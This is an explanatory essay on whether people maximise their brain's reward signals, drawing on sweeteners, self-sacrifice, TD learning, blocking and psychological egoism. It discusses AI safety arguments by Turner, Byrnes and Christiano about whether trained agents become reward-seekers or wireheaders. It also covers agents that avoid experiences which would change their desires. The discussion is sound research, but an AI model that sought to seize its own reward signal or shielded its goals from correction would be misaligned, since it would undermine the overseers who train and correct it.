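# Do people maximise their internal reward signals? The evidence from sweeteners, self-sacrifice and the brain

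## The question and the terms it needs

Circuits in the human brain respond to events such as a sweet taste or a friend's approval, and the response changes what the person is likely to do next time. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether people act to get that response, or for the sake of other things that they came to want because the response once followed them. Two cases, sweeteners and self-sacrifice, seem to give opposite answers.

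A shopper buys a diet cola. As Scientific American's *Artificial Sweeteners Confound the Brain; May Lead to Diet Disaster* explains, the sweetener stimulates receptors on her taste buds just as sugar would, and a nerve carries the signal to the brain. But the can holds almost no calories, so she seems to want the sweet taste without the nutrient that normally comes with it. A soldier sees a live grenade land among his friends and covers it with his body. He has perhaps two or three seconds of experience left, with no sweetness, approval or other reward after that, so he seems to give up everything the shopper is after.

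Both readings are too quick, because the shopper may be trying to lose weight and the soldier may feel a surge of pride as he jumps. We need to distinguish the several things people call "reward" in everyday speech before we can say which facts would settle the matter.

### Signal, circuit, condition and function

In ordinary English, a reward is a thing such as a biscuit, a medal or a bonus. In reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from good and bad results, the term is narrower. The reward signal is an internal quantity that a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken what it just did or thought. A person's reward circuit is the set of brain structures that produce or carry this signal. It includes the midbrain's dopamine neurons and the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain where many of those neurons end. An activation condition is an event that sets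 off the circuit. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each event yields. For example, a sweet taste yields a lot on an empty stomach and less on a full one, while a burnt tongue yields a negative amount.

In this sense, the shopper's reward is the signal her brain produces in response to sweetness on the tongue, not the cola itself. The sweetness is the activation condition. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an outside environment delivering reward to an agent. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) redraws it for an animal with two environments, the outer world and an inner one made of the animal's own bodily systems, and places the source of reward in the inner one. On this account, all rewards are internal. One can therefore get the signal either by bringing about an event that normally causes it or by acting on the circuit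 directly, which researchers call wireheading.

Pleasure is a feeling, whereas the reward signal is defined only by its effect on learning, whether or not the person feels anything. The two may well occur together much of the time, but neuroscientists have reasons to separate even the pull towards a thing (wanting) from the enjoyment of it (liking). In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the everyday word suggests pleasure in a way the mechanism does not justify. He says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals, but he doubts they are the same.

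Reward is also different from evolutionary fitness, which is an organism's success in leaving descendants. Singh and colleagues distinguish a fitness function F, which takes the whole history h of an agent's life and returns one number, from a reward function, which takes the agent's state at a given moment and returns the number that drives its learning. They define the best reward function for a given type of learner as the one that produces the highest average fitness, E[F(h)], across the environments the learner might face. The best reward function doesn't have to resemble the fitness function under this definition, and it didn't in their simulations.

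In one of these simulations, an agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Each step on which it was not hungry added a point of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward function based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent no longer ate often enough. This is a toy world, with exhaustive search standing in for evolution, but it shows that a good reward function can reward things that contribute to fitness only indirectly.

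*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function "aligned with evolution" when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. A liking for sweetness presumably came close to that while sweet things contained sugar, but sweeteners provide the taste without the sugar. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics, attributes the mismatch to the simplicity of the circuit that responds to sweetness, whose model of the world is too crude to identify a convincing sweetener as fake. The same brain also has a much richer model, which includes the word "artificial" on the packet and the fact that labels are generally accurate, so a shopper who buys the sweetener is not deceived. Her purchase shows that something can be rewarding without being nourishing, but it doesn't show whether she wants the reward signal or simply wants something sweet.

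### Four claims in one sentence

"People maximise reward" can mean at least four things. An example from Turner's essay helps to tell them apart. Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work, takes a bite, and the taste releases reward in the brain.

Suppose she went only because she expected the pizza to set off her reward circuit. She was then aiming at the signal, meaning that she acted in order to make the reward signal itself occur. The pizza and friends were means to that end, and a device that produced the same signal in an empty room would have served her equally well.

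She may instead have been aiming at the conditions, meaning the events that set off reward circuits. In that case, she wanted the taste of hot cheese and the sound of people laughing at her jokes. The device in the empty room wouldn't appeal to her, because it supplies neither. But a perfect imitation of the pizza would satisfy her, and a table of hired actors perhaps would too, as long as the experience was right.

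Third, she may have been aiming at objects. These are things in the world, such as food or a friend's company, that she learned to want because reward once followed them. This diner wants to eat pizza and see her friends. If she discovered that the friends were actors, she would feel cheated, even if the evening had gone well until then.

As-if maximisation is a claim about the results of people's choices, not their aims. A person maximises reward in this sense if she chooses the available option that in fact yields the most, whatever she has in mind and even if she has never heard of a reward circuit. She can enjoy an excellent pizza and still fail to maximise, if a night at home with a novel would have produced more reward in total.

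A single evening can serve several aims at once, so the question is how much of human motivation consists of aiming at the reward signal. Turner imagines offering someone a choice between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. He guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry, and concludes that people are usually weakly motivated by experience. Even if his guess is right, it counts as evidence of aiming at the signal only to the extent that pleasure and the signal are the same thing, which Turner doubts.

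### Turner's test

Everyday behaviour rarely distinguishes these claims, and Turner explains why. Suppose an agent receives reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Any process that favours agents with high reward then equally favours agents that reach the goal and agents that reach red objects. Watching such an agent succeed therefore doesn't show which of the three it is pursuing. To find out, one has to separate them and see which the agent follows.

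Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that collects a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In the pizza case, such an agent would choose to receive the reward without eating rather than eat the pizza without receiving the reward. It doesn't have to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it, as long as it consistently chooses this way. Turner expects most trained agents to fail this test, because learning strengthens whatever thoughts led up to a reward, and in this example those thoughts are mostly about pizza. But one can use the test without accepting that argument.

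Someone who aims only at the signal passes the test, and so does an as-if maximiser who takes the larger reward in unfamiliar choices as well as familiar ones. Someone who aims at objects does not. Whether someone who aims at the conditions passes depends on what counts as the task. The shopper who chooses a diet drink looks like a reward optimizer if the task is to take in sugar, because she has chosen reward without the task. But if the task is to taste something sweet, she has completed it, and her choice isn't evidence either way. A test without this ambiguity would offer her the reward signal with no sweet taste.

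### The reward hypothesis and the missing scorekeeper

Some of the confusion comes from a well-known principle of reinforcement learning. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call it the reward hypothesis. It holds that every goal or purpose amounts to making one running total as large as possible on average, the total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. In symbols, the agent chooses its actions so as to maximise

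E[R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …],

where each R is the reward at one step; many versions shrink the later terms so that distant rewards count for less. To make a robot collect empty cans, for instance, an engineer might give it +1 for each can.

Researchers dispute whether every goal fits this mould. Abel and colleagues include the hypothesis among their dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which it holds and arrived at five requirements on an agent's preferences. One of these, completeness, requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes, which rules out a person who cannot rank justice against mercy. Another, independence, requires that blending two options with the same third option does not reverse the preference between them.

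Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things break these rules. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death under a limit. Visiting a dangerous feeding ground every day may exceed the limit, while visiting every other day may stay within it, so mixing in a safe option can turn an unacceptable plan into the preferred one. Maximising the average of a single reward does not reproduce that pattern. The example depends on treating the limit as strict, because an animal that traded food against danger at a steady rate would fit the hypothesis well enough.

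The hypothesis concerns how one can describe a goal. An observer could write down a reward function that assigns an enormous value if the soldier's friends survive, and the soldier who covers the grenade would then count as a maximiser. But that value exists only in the observer's notation, since the friends go on living after the soldier's brain has stopped producing any signal. As-if maximisation has content only if "reward" means the signal that the brain actually produces, so the word has that meaning from here on.

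Explaining where the brain's reward signal comes from is a separate problem, which Juechems and Summerfield call the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?* (2019). A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in score as reward through a dedicated channel, with no need to interpret it. A human player sees digits on a screen and has to interpret them. Outside the laboratory, animals receive no score for their actions and have no obvious sense organ for detecting one. An animal senses things like the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out what these are worth.

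The standard reply is that evolution supplied fixed rules for turning sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue, but they point out that a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. They propose that the brain tracks desired states, or setpoints, along many dimensions, and that reward is how much closer an action brings the current state to the desired one. For a thirsty animal offered only water, this reward equals the volume it drinks, which would explain why the standard account works so well in the laboratory. In people, the dimensions might include financial stability or moral worth.

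This is a proposal in an opinion article, and Hamidi and Deacon note that setpoint theories still need evolution to explain the setpoints. If the proposal is right, the goal comes before the reward, because the brain computes reward from the distance to something already wanted. A brain that computes its own reward may also do so from thoughts and beliefs as well as from tastes. In that case, the soldier's conviction that he is saving his friends could itself be rewarding in the seconds before the blast.

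### What each claim predicts

Because of that last possibility, the grenade case does not refute reward maximisation outright. Let A be the reward that the soldier's brain produces between his decision and his death, and let B be the total reward he would receive over the rest of his life if he stood back. Covering the grenade maximises reward only if A is greater than B. B may be small, or even negative, if he would die in the explosion anyway or live on in unbearable shame, and it is smaller if distant rewards count for very little. For a healthy young man who could escape, A would have to be extraordinarily large. A soldier who aims at the signal might also jump because he misjudges A or B, but that error would still violate as-if maximisation, which concerns the reward he actually gets.

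Buying a diet drink is even weaker evidence, because it is consistent with all four claims. The claims differ on what the shopper would do if only the taste, only the label or only the signal changed.

| Claim | Diet drink | Grenade |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming at the signal | She would give up the drink, taste included, for a stronger signal produced directly. | He covers it only if he expects more reward from his last seconds than from the rest of his life. |
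| Aiming at the conditions | She picks the drink that tastes best, whatever it contains, and turns down a signal that comes without a taste. | He covers it only for something he will live to experience, such as the belief that his friends are safe. A false belief would do. |
| Aiming at objects | Her choice changes with what she believes the drink contains or does to her body, even if the taste stays the same. | He covers it if he wants his friends to live and thinks that his body will shield them. A false belief in their safety would not do. |
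| As-if maximisation | With experience she settles on the drink that yields more reward in total, including any that sugar sets off after she swallows it. | He covers it only when standing back would in fact have brought him less reward. |

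## What learning theory predicts

People learn to want things like pizza, and the reward signal presumably plays a part. Theories of learning describe how the signal changes people, so they give some reason to expect one of the four claims over the others, even before any experiment. Those who have worked through these theories disagree about what they predict, largely because people learn in at least two ways. Model-free learning stores habits and values from past experience. Model-based learning builds a model of the world that a person can use to imagine outcomes before choosing.

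### A child learns about candy

The standard learning rule starts from a forecast. Let V(s), the value function, be a child's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from situation s. When she moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, the reward prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

In words, this is the reward she received, plus what she now expects to follow, minus what she expected before. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ, which moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. The learning rate α sets how far it moves.

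Suppose a child who has never eaten candy sees a wrapped piece, unwraps it and eats it, which yields a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.5 and every estimate start at zero. The first time, unwrapping produces no error, because her estimates before and after it are both zero. Eating produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of unwrapped candy rises to 5. The second time, unwrapping produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, because she now values the unwrapped candy, and eating produces an error of only 10 + 0 − 5 = 5.

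| Candy | Error on unwrapping | New value of wrapped candy | Error on eating | New value of unwrapped candy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4th | 3.38 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| 5th | 2.25 | 7.31 | 0.63 | 9.69 |

As she eats more candies, the two values settle at 9 and 10, and both errors fall to zero. The hundredth candy yields as much reward as the first, at least if she is equally hungry, but she learns nothing from it. An empty wrapper would now produce an error of −9. An unexpected candy produces a positive error before she tastes it, and many dopamine neurons respond in a broadly similar way.

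V is a forecast of reward, so a child who always picks the option with the highest V picks the most rewarding one, as far as her experience allows. This supports as-if maximisation in familiar situations. But the high value is attached to the candy and its wrapper, and she can act on it without having any idea of reward, so the rule alone doesn't establish what she is aiming at.

### Why a later idea gains no pull

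Years later, the same child learns from neuroscience that eating candy sets off certain signals in her brain, and that these signals accompany the reward every time. Will she start to want the signals?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, uses this example in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) to explain why she may not. Suppose her forecast is the sum of the weights of the ideas she has in mind, and each error changes each of those weights by half the size of the error. "Candy" already has a weight of 10, and "signals in my brain" starts at 0. When she eats a candy with both ideas in mind, the error is 10 − (10 + 0) = 0, so the new idea gains nothing. If she had eaten only the five candies in the table before this one, the error would be 0.31 and the new idea would gain 0.16.

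The result would be different if she had held both ideas from the start. Her first candy would produce an error of 10, each idea would gain 5, and later candies would produce no error. The signals without the candy would then have a pull of 5 instead of almost none, although she would know the same facts in both cases.

Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that the experimenter later adds to the tone. Extending this result to a belief about one's own brain is a guess, though a reasonable one. The argument also requires the existing idea to predict the reward well. If candy gives a reward of 10 to a hungry child and 2 to a full one, prediction errors remain, and any idea that accounts for them can gain weight, whether it is "I'm hungry" or "this will set off my reward circuit strongly".

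Blocking also doesn't stop someone from learning to want the signal once they have experienced it directly. If a drug yields a reward of 50 when someone expected nothing, the prediction error is 50. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes notes that a person or animal wants an addictive drug again after a few doses. Receiving a reward can therefore affect what a person wants very differently from knowing about it.

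### What the diner was thinking about

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that learning strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward, and this argument doesn't depend on the errors having vanished. Credit assignment is the step that picks out those thoughts. Before her first bite of pizza, the diner had probably been thinking that it would be fun to see her friends and that the pizza shop was nearby. She had also carried out small routines, such as taking out her wallet at the till and lifting the slice to her mouth. Learning makes these thoughts and routines more likely on similar evenings. If she wasn't thinking about reward, learning had no thought about reward to strengthen.

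Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He also allows that learning can create thoughts the diner never had, such as "I shouldn't buy pizza when I'm mostly full". Thoughts about reward could therefore arise too, but the argument is that learning has no special tendency to produce them.

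Turner describes how the diner could come to seek reward itself. If she had gone out thinking that the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, learning would strengthen that thought, and she would act for the sake of reward more often. But he sees no reason to expect such thoughts to come first. An agent that earns reward by putting away trash in a blue room could equally well start out thinking that its work leads to a blue wall, yet nobody predicts that it will become fixated on blue walls.

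The comparison is less convincing for people than for a simple machine. Blue walls are incidental to the work, but pleasure often accompanies reward, and people notice and talk about pleasure from early childhood. A toddler who says "yummy" is thinking of something close to the reward signal as she eats. Whether it is close enough depends on how pleasure relates to that signal.

### The drug on the far side of the world

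Turner seems to be contradicted by well-known theorems showing that certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that yields the most reward possible. Value iteration, for example, keeps a value estimate for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. Suppose a drug worth 1,000 lies a hundred steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. After enough rounds of updating, the value of setting off towards the drug is 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, which is far more than the 10 that a candy within reach is worth. In Turner's version, the drug is cocaine on the other side of the world, and the learner has to travel there and take it.

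People don't live like this, and Turner explains why the theorems don't apply to them. The theorems assume that value from every situation gets back to the learner. Without a complete model of the world, a learner can ensure this only by trying everything, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon die. Someone who has never taken cocaine has never had a prediction error from it, so she has no learned value to pass back to the decision to buy a plane ticket.

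This removes one reason to expect people to maximise reward, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that they won't. A person who plans can learn about the drug from books or friends and work out that it would be rewarding, so Turner needs another explanation for why that person stays at home.

Turner's explanation is that a person already cares about other things, such as dogs, by the time she can imagine triggering her own reward signal, or "wireheading". She can foresee that wireheading would train her to want more of it, and that she would then stop looking after dogs. Because she cares about dogs now, she sees that as a bad outcome and refuses. An infant can't reason this way, so Turner advises keeping cocaine away from infants.

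He concedes that some people value reward strongly for its own sake and that many seem to value it weakly. He considers this the strongest remaining evidence for the view he is arguing against.

### A note that leaves out planning

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Under these methods, roughly speaking, an action that led to more reward than usual becomes more probable in similar situations, and the agent can act without imagining any outcome. Habits such as reaching for a wallet may work like this. A person deciding whether to enlist in the army imagines the consequences, so the note excludes the kind of choice that matters most in the soldier's case. Turner says in the essay that he thinks its key lessons apply more generally, but he had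 looked at only a few model-based cases.

The line between the two kinds of learner is also less clear than the note suggests. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that model-free training can itself produce an agent that pursues reward. The contributor imagines two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE, a model-free algorithm, trains a simple network with no input to choose the left lever every time. When training stops and the levers swap places, the network keeps choosing left. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After the same training and swap, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches without being retrained. Model-free training has therefore produced a network that keeps track of where the reward is. The contributor adds that evolution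 can't plan either, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go.

The same contributor suggests a way to recognise a planner. If you tell a person that you have moved her cheese, she goes straight to the new place, whereas a mouse has to fail at the old place a few times first. This shows that people can plan, but not what they want, since someone who wants the cheese and someone who wants the signal it sets off would both go to the new place. It is also uncertain how much access the planning parts of a human brain have to its reward signal, whereas the network with a memory received its rewards as an input.

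### A planner with edited desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes divides the learner into a planner and a much simpler editing process. The planner has a model of the world and a set of desires, and it chooses the plan it finds most desirable. The editing process changes those desires to match the reward signal. If the planner gives an event 10 points of desirability and the event yields a reward of −5, the editing process lowers the desirability of whatever the planner had in mind at the time. This rule of thumb is crude because the editing process doesn't understand the world or what the desires are about.

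The planner can't look up a reward in advance. It has to learn from experience, as when someone expects a film to bore her the second time and then likes it even more. So it works with estimates about things in its model of the world, such as films, food and friends.

Byrnes describes the two parts together as a reward-maximising agent, because the editing process keeps pulling the desires towards whatever yields reward. He describes the planner on its own as a desire-driven agent. One can therefore hold both that the whole system tends towards as-if maximisation and that the planner usually aims at objects. Byrnes treats it as almost true by definition that the brain picks the most desirable plan available. If someone says she exercised although she didn't want to, he replies that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. If "desire" is used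 this way, the fact that people do what they most desire is not evidence that they seek reward.

The planner's model of the world can include the reward signal itself, so the planner may come to want reward too. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward, other things being equal) from a strong one (wanting more reward and caring about nothing else). If wanting pleasure amounts to wanting reward, which Byrnes doubts, then almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

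He gives three factors that affect whether the drive appears and how strong it is:

- **Timing.** If credit goes mainly to whatever came slightly before the prediction error, the reward signal itself arrives too late to receive much.
- **"Finders keepers".** The first idea that predicts a reward well removes the error and so keeps its place, as "candy" did against "signals in my brain".
- **Priors.** The brain may prefer to credit simple patterns in the senses, such as a sweet smell, over abstract knowledge. Byrnes says he is still confused about how this works.

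The timing argument has a gap, because a person can think of the signal before it arrives. A smoker who looks forward to the first puff already has its effect in mind, and that thought could get the credit. The conclusion therefore depends more on "finders keepers", which works only for rewards that some earlier desire already predicts.

Byrnes also describes how a thought could produce reward. When someone considers eating a salty cracker, part of her brain predicts that this will bring in salt. If she is short of salt, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which monitor the state of the body, then send a positive reward for having the thought. The reward depends on both the state of her body and what she has learned about crackers. If beliefs about other people can affect reward in the same way, the soldier's conviction could produce reward before the blast.

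### Desires that fit too loosely or too closely

How well a person's desires match her reward function can change over time. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes considers what happens as experience keeps editing those desires. He is writing about a future AI that learns as the brain does, but he takes many of his examples from people. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not her desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives her a new desire. As experiences that change her desires accumulate, those desires fit the reward function more and more closely, even in unusual cases where reward and the things that usually accompany it occur separately. Wireheading is an extreme example of too close a fit. If the editing stops early, her desires fit the reward function only loosely and keep the shape that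 early experience gave them.

People sometimes deliberately keep their desires from matching their reward signals more closely. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, which he calls deliberate incomplete exploration. He also imagines a man in the middle of a long disarmament project who turns down a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed and knows that, once content, he would stop working on it. This is Turner's explanation of why people refuse to wirehead, applied to someone who can foresee how the experience would change him.

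People don't resist every change in their desires, though. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He also thinks that learning sometimes stops changing a desire without the person deciding to stop it. In his view, experience changes our compassion mainly when other people are physically present, so most of us don't unlearn it when our friends are out of sight.

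The 2025 account implies that the order of experiences matters. If desires fit the reward function only loosely, two people with similar reward functions can want quite different things because one met music first and the other met gambling. A close fit would give them much the same desires. Byrnes regards this potential for divergence as a reason loosely fitted desires are harder to predict.

### Christiano's objections

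Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned Turner's reasoning in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a learner that understands the world well and chooses whatever it expects to yield reward will get more reward than one that simply tries to complete the task, because it gains whenever the two aims call for different actions. Training that favours higher reward should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Christiano also doubted that a thought has to be present before learning can build on it. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to use the meanings of words, although it presumably started without them.

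Turner replied that learning builds whatever the agent needs in order to choose the right action. A network that has to get out of a maze must distinguish exits from walls, but it doesn't need to represent where the computer stores its reward. He also described an agent that has come to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and knows of a blueberry that gives 100. If the agent can foresee that the blueberry would change what it likes, it will stay away. Another commenter found this strange, because an agent that can predict how a reward will change its desires can surely predict the reward too, and an ordinary model-based agent would go and get the blueberry.

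Byrnes took a middle position and argued that incomplete exploration matters a great deal. Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration could lead a learner to want the task instead of the reward, unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Byrnes replied that a strong match in the first few experiences might be enough. The learner may then come to want the task, the reward or both, and one that mostly wants the task can avoid situations that would change what it wants.

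For people, the match between what they want and what is rewarding is imperfect from the start. Pizza is less rewarding on a full stomach, and friends are sometimes tiresome. A person can learn these exceptions one by one, coming to want pizza when she is hungry and company when she is lonely, without thinking about reward. A desire for reward itself would cover all the exceptions at once, so the more exceptions there are, the more she would gain by acquiring it. Neither side in the exchange offered a way to measure which of the two people learn.

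Christiano had a different objection to using people as evidence. He thinks the human brain contains a lot besides reward learning, and that some motives, such as the fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed, don't look like products of reward learning. If evolution supplied these by some other route, a mother who gives up her own comfort for her child shows little about what reward learning does to a mind. Turner had argued from evolution that selecting for reward needn't produce reward-seekers, because selecting for fitness didn't produce people who aim to maximise fitness. Christiano replied that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren.

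Byrnes gives innate rewards a larger role in shaping human goals than Christiano does. Even so, where Turner concludes that an agent won't try to maximise reward, Byrnes said he would claim only that it won't necessarily try. The arguments about blocking and exploration support Byrnes's version better, since both depend on what a person happened to learn first.

### Maximising badly

Seth Herd, who has done cognitive neuroscience research focused on dopamine, argues the opposite in his answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, saying that people do optimise for reward. He accepts that they seem not to, because people sacrifice themselves and usually say they would refuse the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that replaces a person's life with a simulation full of wonderful experiences. He attributes this to people being bad at optimising for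 reward.

On his account, someone facing an important decision imagines a few striking outcomes, estimates how rewarding each would be and roughly averages the results. To see how this could go wrong, suppose a woman considering the machine pictures her family's suffering, which she scores at −80, and two delightful afternoons, which she scores at +10 each. The average is −20, so she refuses. Her calculation leaves out thousands of other delightful afternoons she didn't picture, and gives great weight to suffering she wouldn't know about once inside.

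Better planners should make fewer of these mistakes, and Herd expects more rational and capable people to pursue future reward more strictly and accurately. His example is sophisticated hedonists with a great deal of money and time who say things like "I love new experiences". He takes this to be a desire for reward with almost all the particulars removed, but it could just as well be a desire for new experiences. Herd says his answer rests on theory and isn't the empirical one the questioner wanted.

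His account needs a limit on what counts as a mistake, because no choice could count against it if every refusal of reward is an error and every acceptance is a success. The averaging rule provides a limit by implying that a refusal should weaken when the person pictures the outcomes more evenly.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, appears to have written a reply to Herd that quotes his work at length. According to the reply, abler people might pursue reward slightly more often, but the effect can't be strong, because some very rational and capable people do the opposite when reward conflicts with what they hold most dear. In the reply's analogy, classical music wouldn't be the real target of musical taste even if more intelligent people preferred it to K-pop.

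The passages quoted in the reply come from *The Life-Goals Framework*, in which Gloor (2022) argues that a person can adopt a goal because it meets some need, then come to care about it independently of that need. He applies this to hedonists too. Someone who wants as many happy days as possible should perhaps spend the next few decades working on life extension, with little enjoyment along the way. Only her distant future selves would benefit, and working for them can feel like working for somebody else. If she does it, she shows that she can care about something other than her own pleasure, and she might have used that ability for a different goal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people pursue immediate pleasure, but a weaker one to Herd, whose ideal planner adds up future reward and would make the same sacrifice.

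In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx tries to combine parts of both views by distinguishing the reward signals that update a learner from the target the learner aims at. On this proposal, reward signals are evidence about a more basic kind of value, and the mind aims at that value. Similarly, someone who wants a warm room uses a thermometer to correct her beliefs about the temperature, but holding a match under the bulb wouldn't warm the room.

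### Observations that would separate the accounts

Ordinary choices won't settle this dispute either. A better test would be to study people who know about a direct way to trigger the reward signal but have never tried it. If Byrnes is right about "finders keepers", just knowing about it should create little desire, but trying it a few times should create a lot. If Herd is right, people who can predict the reward accurately should already want it strongly. Curiosity would complicate the comparison, since people try many things once.

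Another test would vary the order of learning. Two groups would try an unfamiliar pleasure, with one learning beforehand which brain signals it sets off and the other learning this only after the pleasure had become familiar. Blocking predicts that the first group will be more drawn to a substitute that produces the signals without the experience. If the groups don't differ, either blocking doesn't extend to abstract ideas of this kind or people don't credit such ideas with the reward at all.

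Turner's explanation of why people refuse to wirehead depends on their fear of becoming someone with different desires. People should therefore be much more willing to accept one brief session, with a credible guarantee that it would leave no craving, than a lifetime of wireheading. If they refused the brief session just as firmly, they would need some other reason, such as wanting their experiences to be real. De Font Reaulx's proposal suggests that they might treat the signal as a false reading and give it little weight.

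An experiment could test Herd's account by correcting the errors he describes. Participants would first decide whether to enter the experience machine as it is usually described, then decide again after picturing its good and bad outcomes in proportion to how long each would last. Herd should expect more people to accept the second time, with the largest increase among the best planners. Gloor would expect many of the best planners to keep refusing. Some participants might change their minds only after a guarantee that their families would be well cared for. They would be harder to classify, because the guarantee both removes a painful thought and protects people they love.

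Testing Christiano's doubt requires evidence about where desires come from. If people whose brains learn poorly from reward still came to fear death and to want their children to thrive, those desires would probably come from something other than reward learning. Parents' sacrifices would then be weak evidence about reward learning either way.

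## Whether every motive is a desire for reward

A woman who turns down a drug because she wants to keep looking after her dogs seems to want something other than reward. A sceptic can reply that she must have found refusing more rewarding than accepting, or she wouldn't have refused. The sceptic can say the same of a father who sits up all night with a sick baby, or a soldier who covers a grenade with his body. If the sceptic is right, no sacrifice could show that people aim at anything besides their own reward.

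Psychological egoism, which is much older than the study of dopamine, is the claim that every person's ultimate aim is always some benefit to themselves. Psychological hedonism adds that this benefit is pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Both views allow that people want to help each other. They are claims about ultimate desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because she thinks satisfying it will get her something else she wants, as when someone who wants an espresso comes to want to walk to the café. Egoists hold that every desire to help is instrumental.

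### The case for egoism

The strongest form of egoism allows that the father isn't calculating and would sincerely say that he only wants the baby to get well. But people often don't know their own motives, so he may be wrong about what he ultimately wants. He would feel dreadful if he went to bed, and perhaps his concern for the baby depends on his desire to avoid that feeling.

*Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1978) lists several reasons people give for egoism. Getting what we want usually feels good, we often flatter ourselves about our motives, and parents use rewards and punishments to teach children to be kind. Egoism is also attractively simple, because it explains everything people do in the same way.

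These reasons don't establish much. Feinberg accepts that self-deception is common, but says that showing it is universal would take a great deal of evidence. *Psychological Egoism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that simplicity can break a tie between two theories that are otherwise equally good, but it can't do more than that. The article also cites evidence that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help someone who seems to need it. Children that young have had little time to learn that helping others benefits them, although an egoist could say that the expectation of a benefit is innate.

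Another argument for egoism confuses satisfying a desire, which only requires that the desired thing happen, with feeling satisfied. The argument is that a person always acts to satisfy a desire of her own, so she is always seeking her own satisfaction. But suppose a dying woman wants her daughter to recover, and the daughter recovers a week after the woman's funeral. The woman's desire was satisfied, but she felt no satisfaction. Some theories do define a person's interests as the satisfaction of her desires, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, the most plausible versions count only desires that concern herself.

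Egoism is also broader than the claim that people aim at the reward signal. An egoist can accept that a miser wants gold for its own sake, in which case the miser is aiming at an object. Hedonism is closer to that claim, to the extent that pleasure and the reward signal go together. Either view is false if people have even one ultimate desire of another kind, and that desire doesn't have to be benevolent. Feinberg points out that people ruin themselves to injure an enemy. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. The man could arrange this in his will, knowing that he would never see it.

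### Butler's stone and Lincoln's pigs

The best-known reply to hedonism comes from Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, in sermons published in 1726. It has four steps:

1. People enjoy getting some things and not others. They enjoy eating food, for example, but not swallowing a stone.
2. The difference is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones.
3. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on a desire for food that was there beforehand.
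4. That desire is for the food and not for the pleasure, so people want things other than pleasure.

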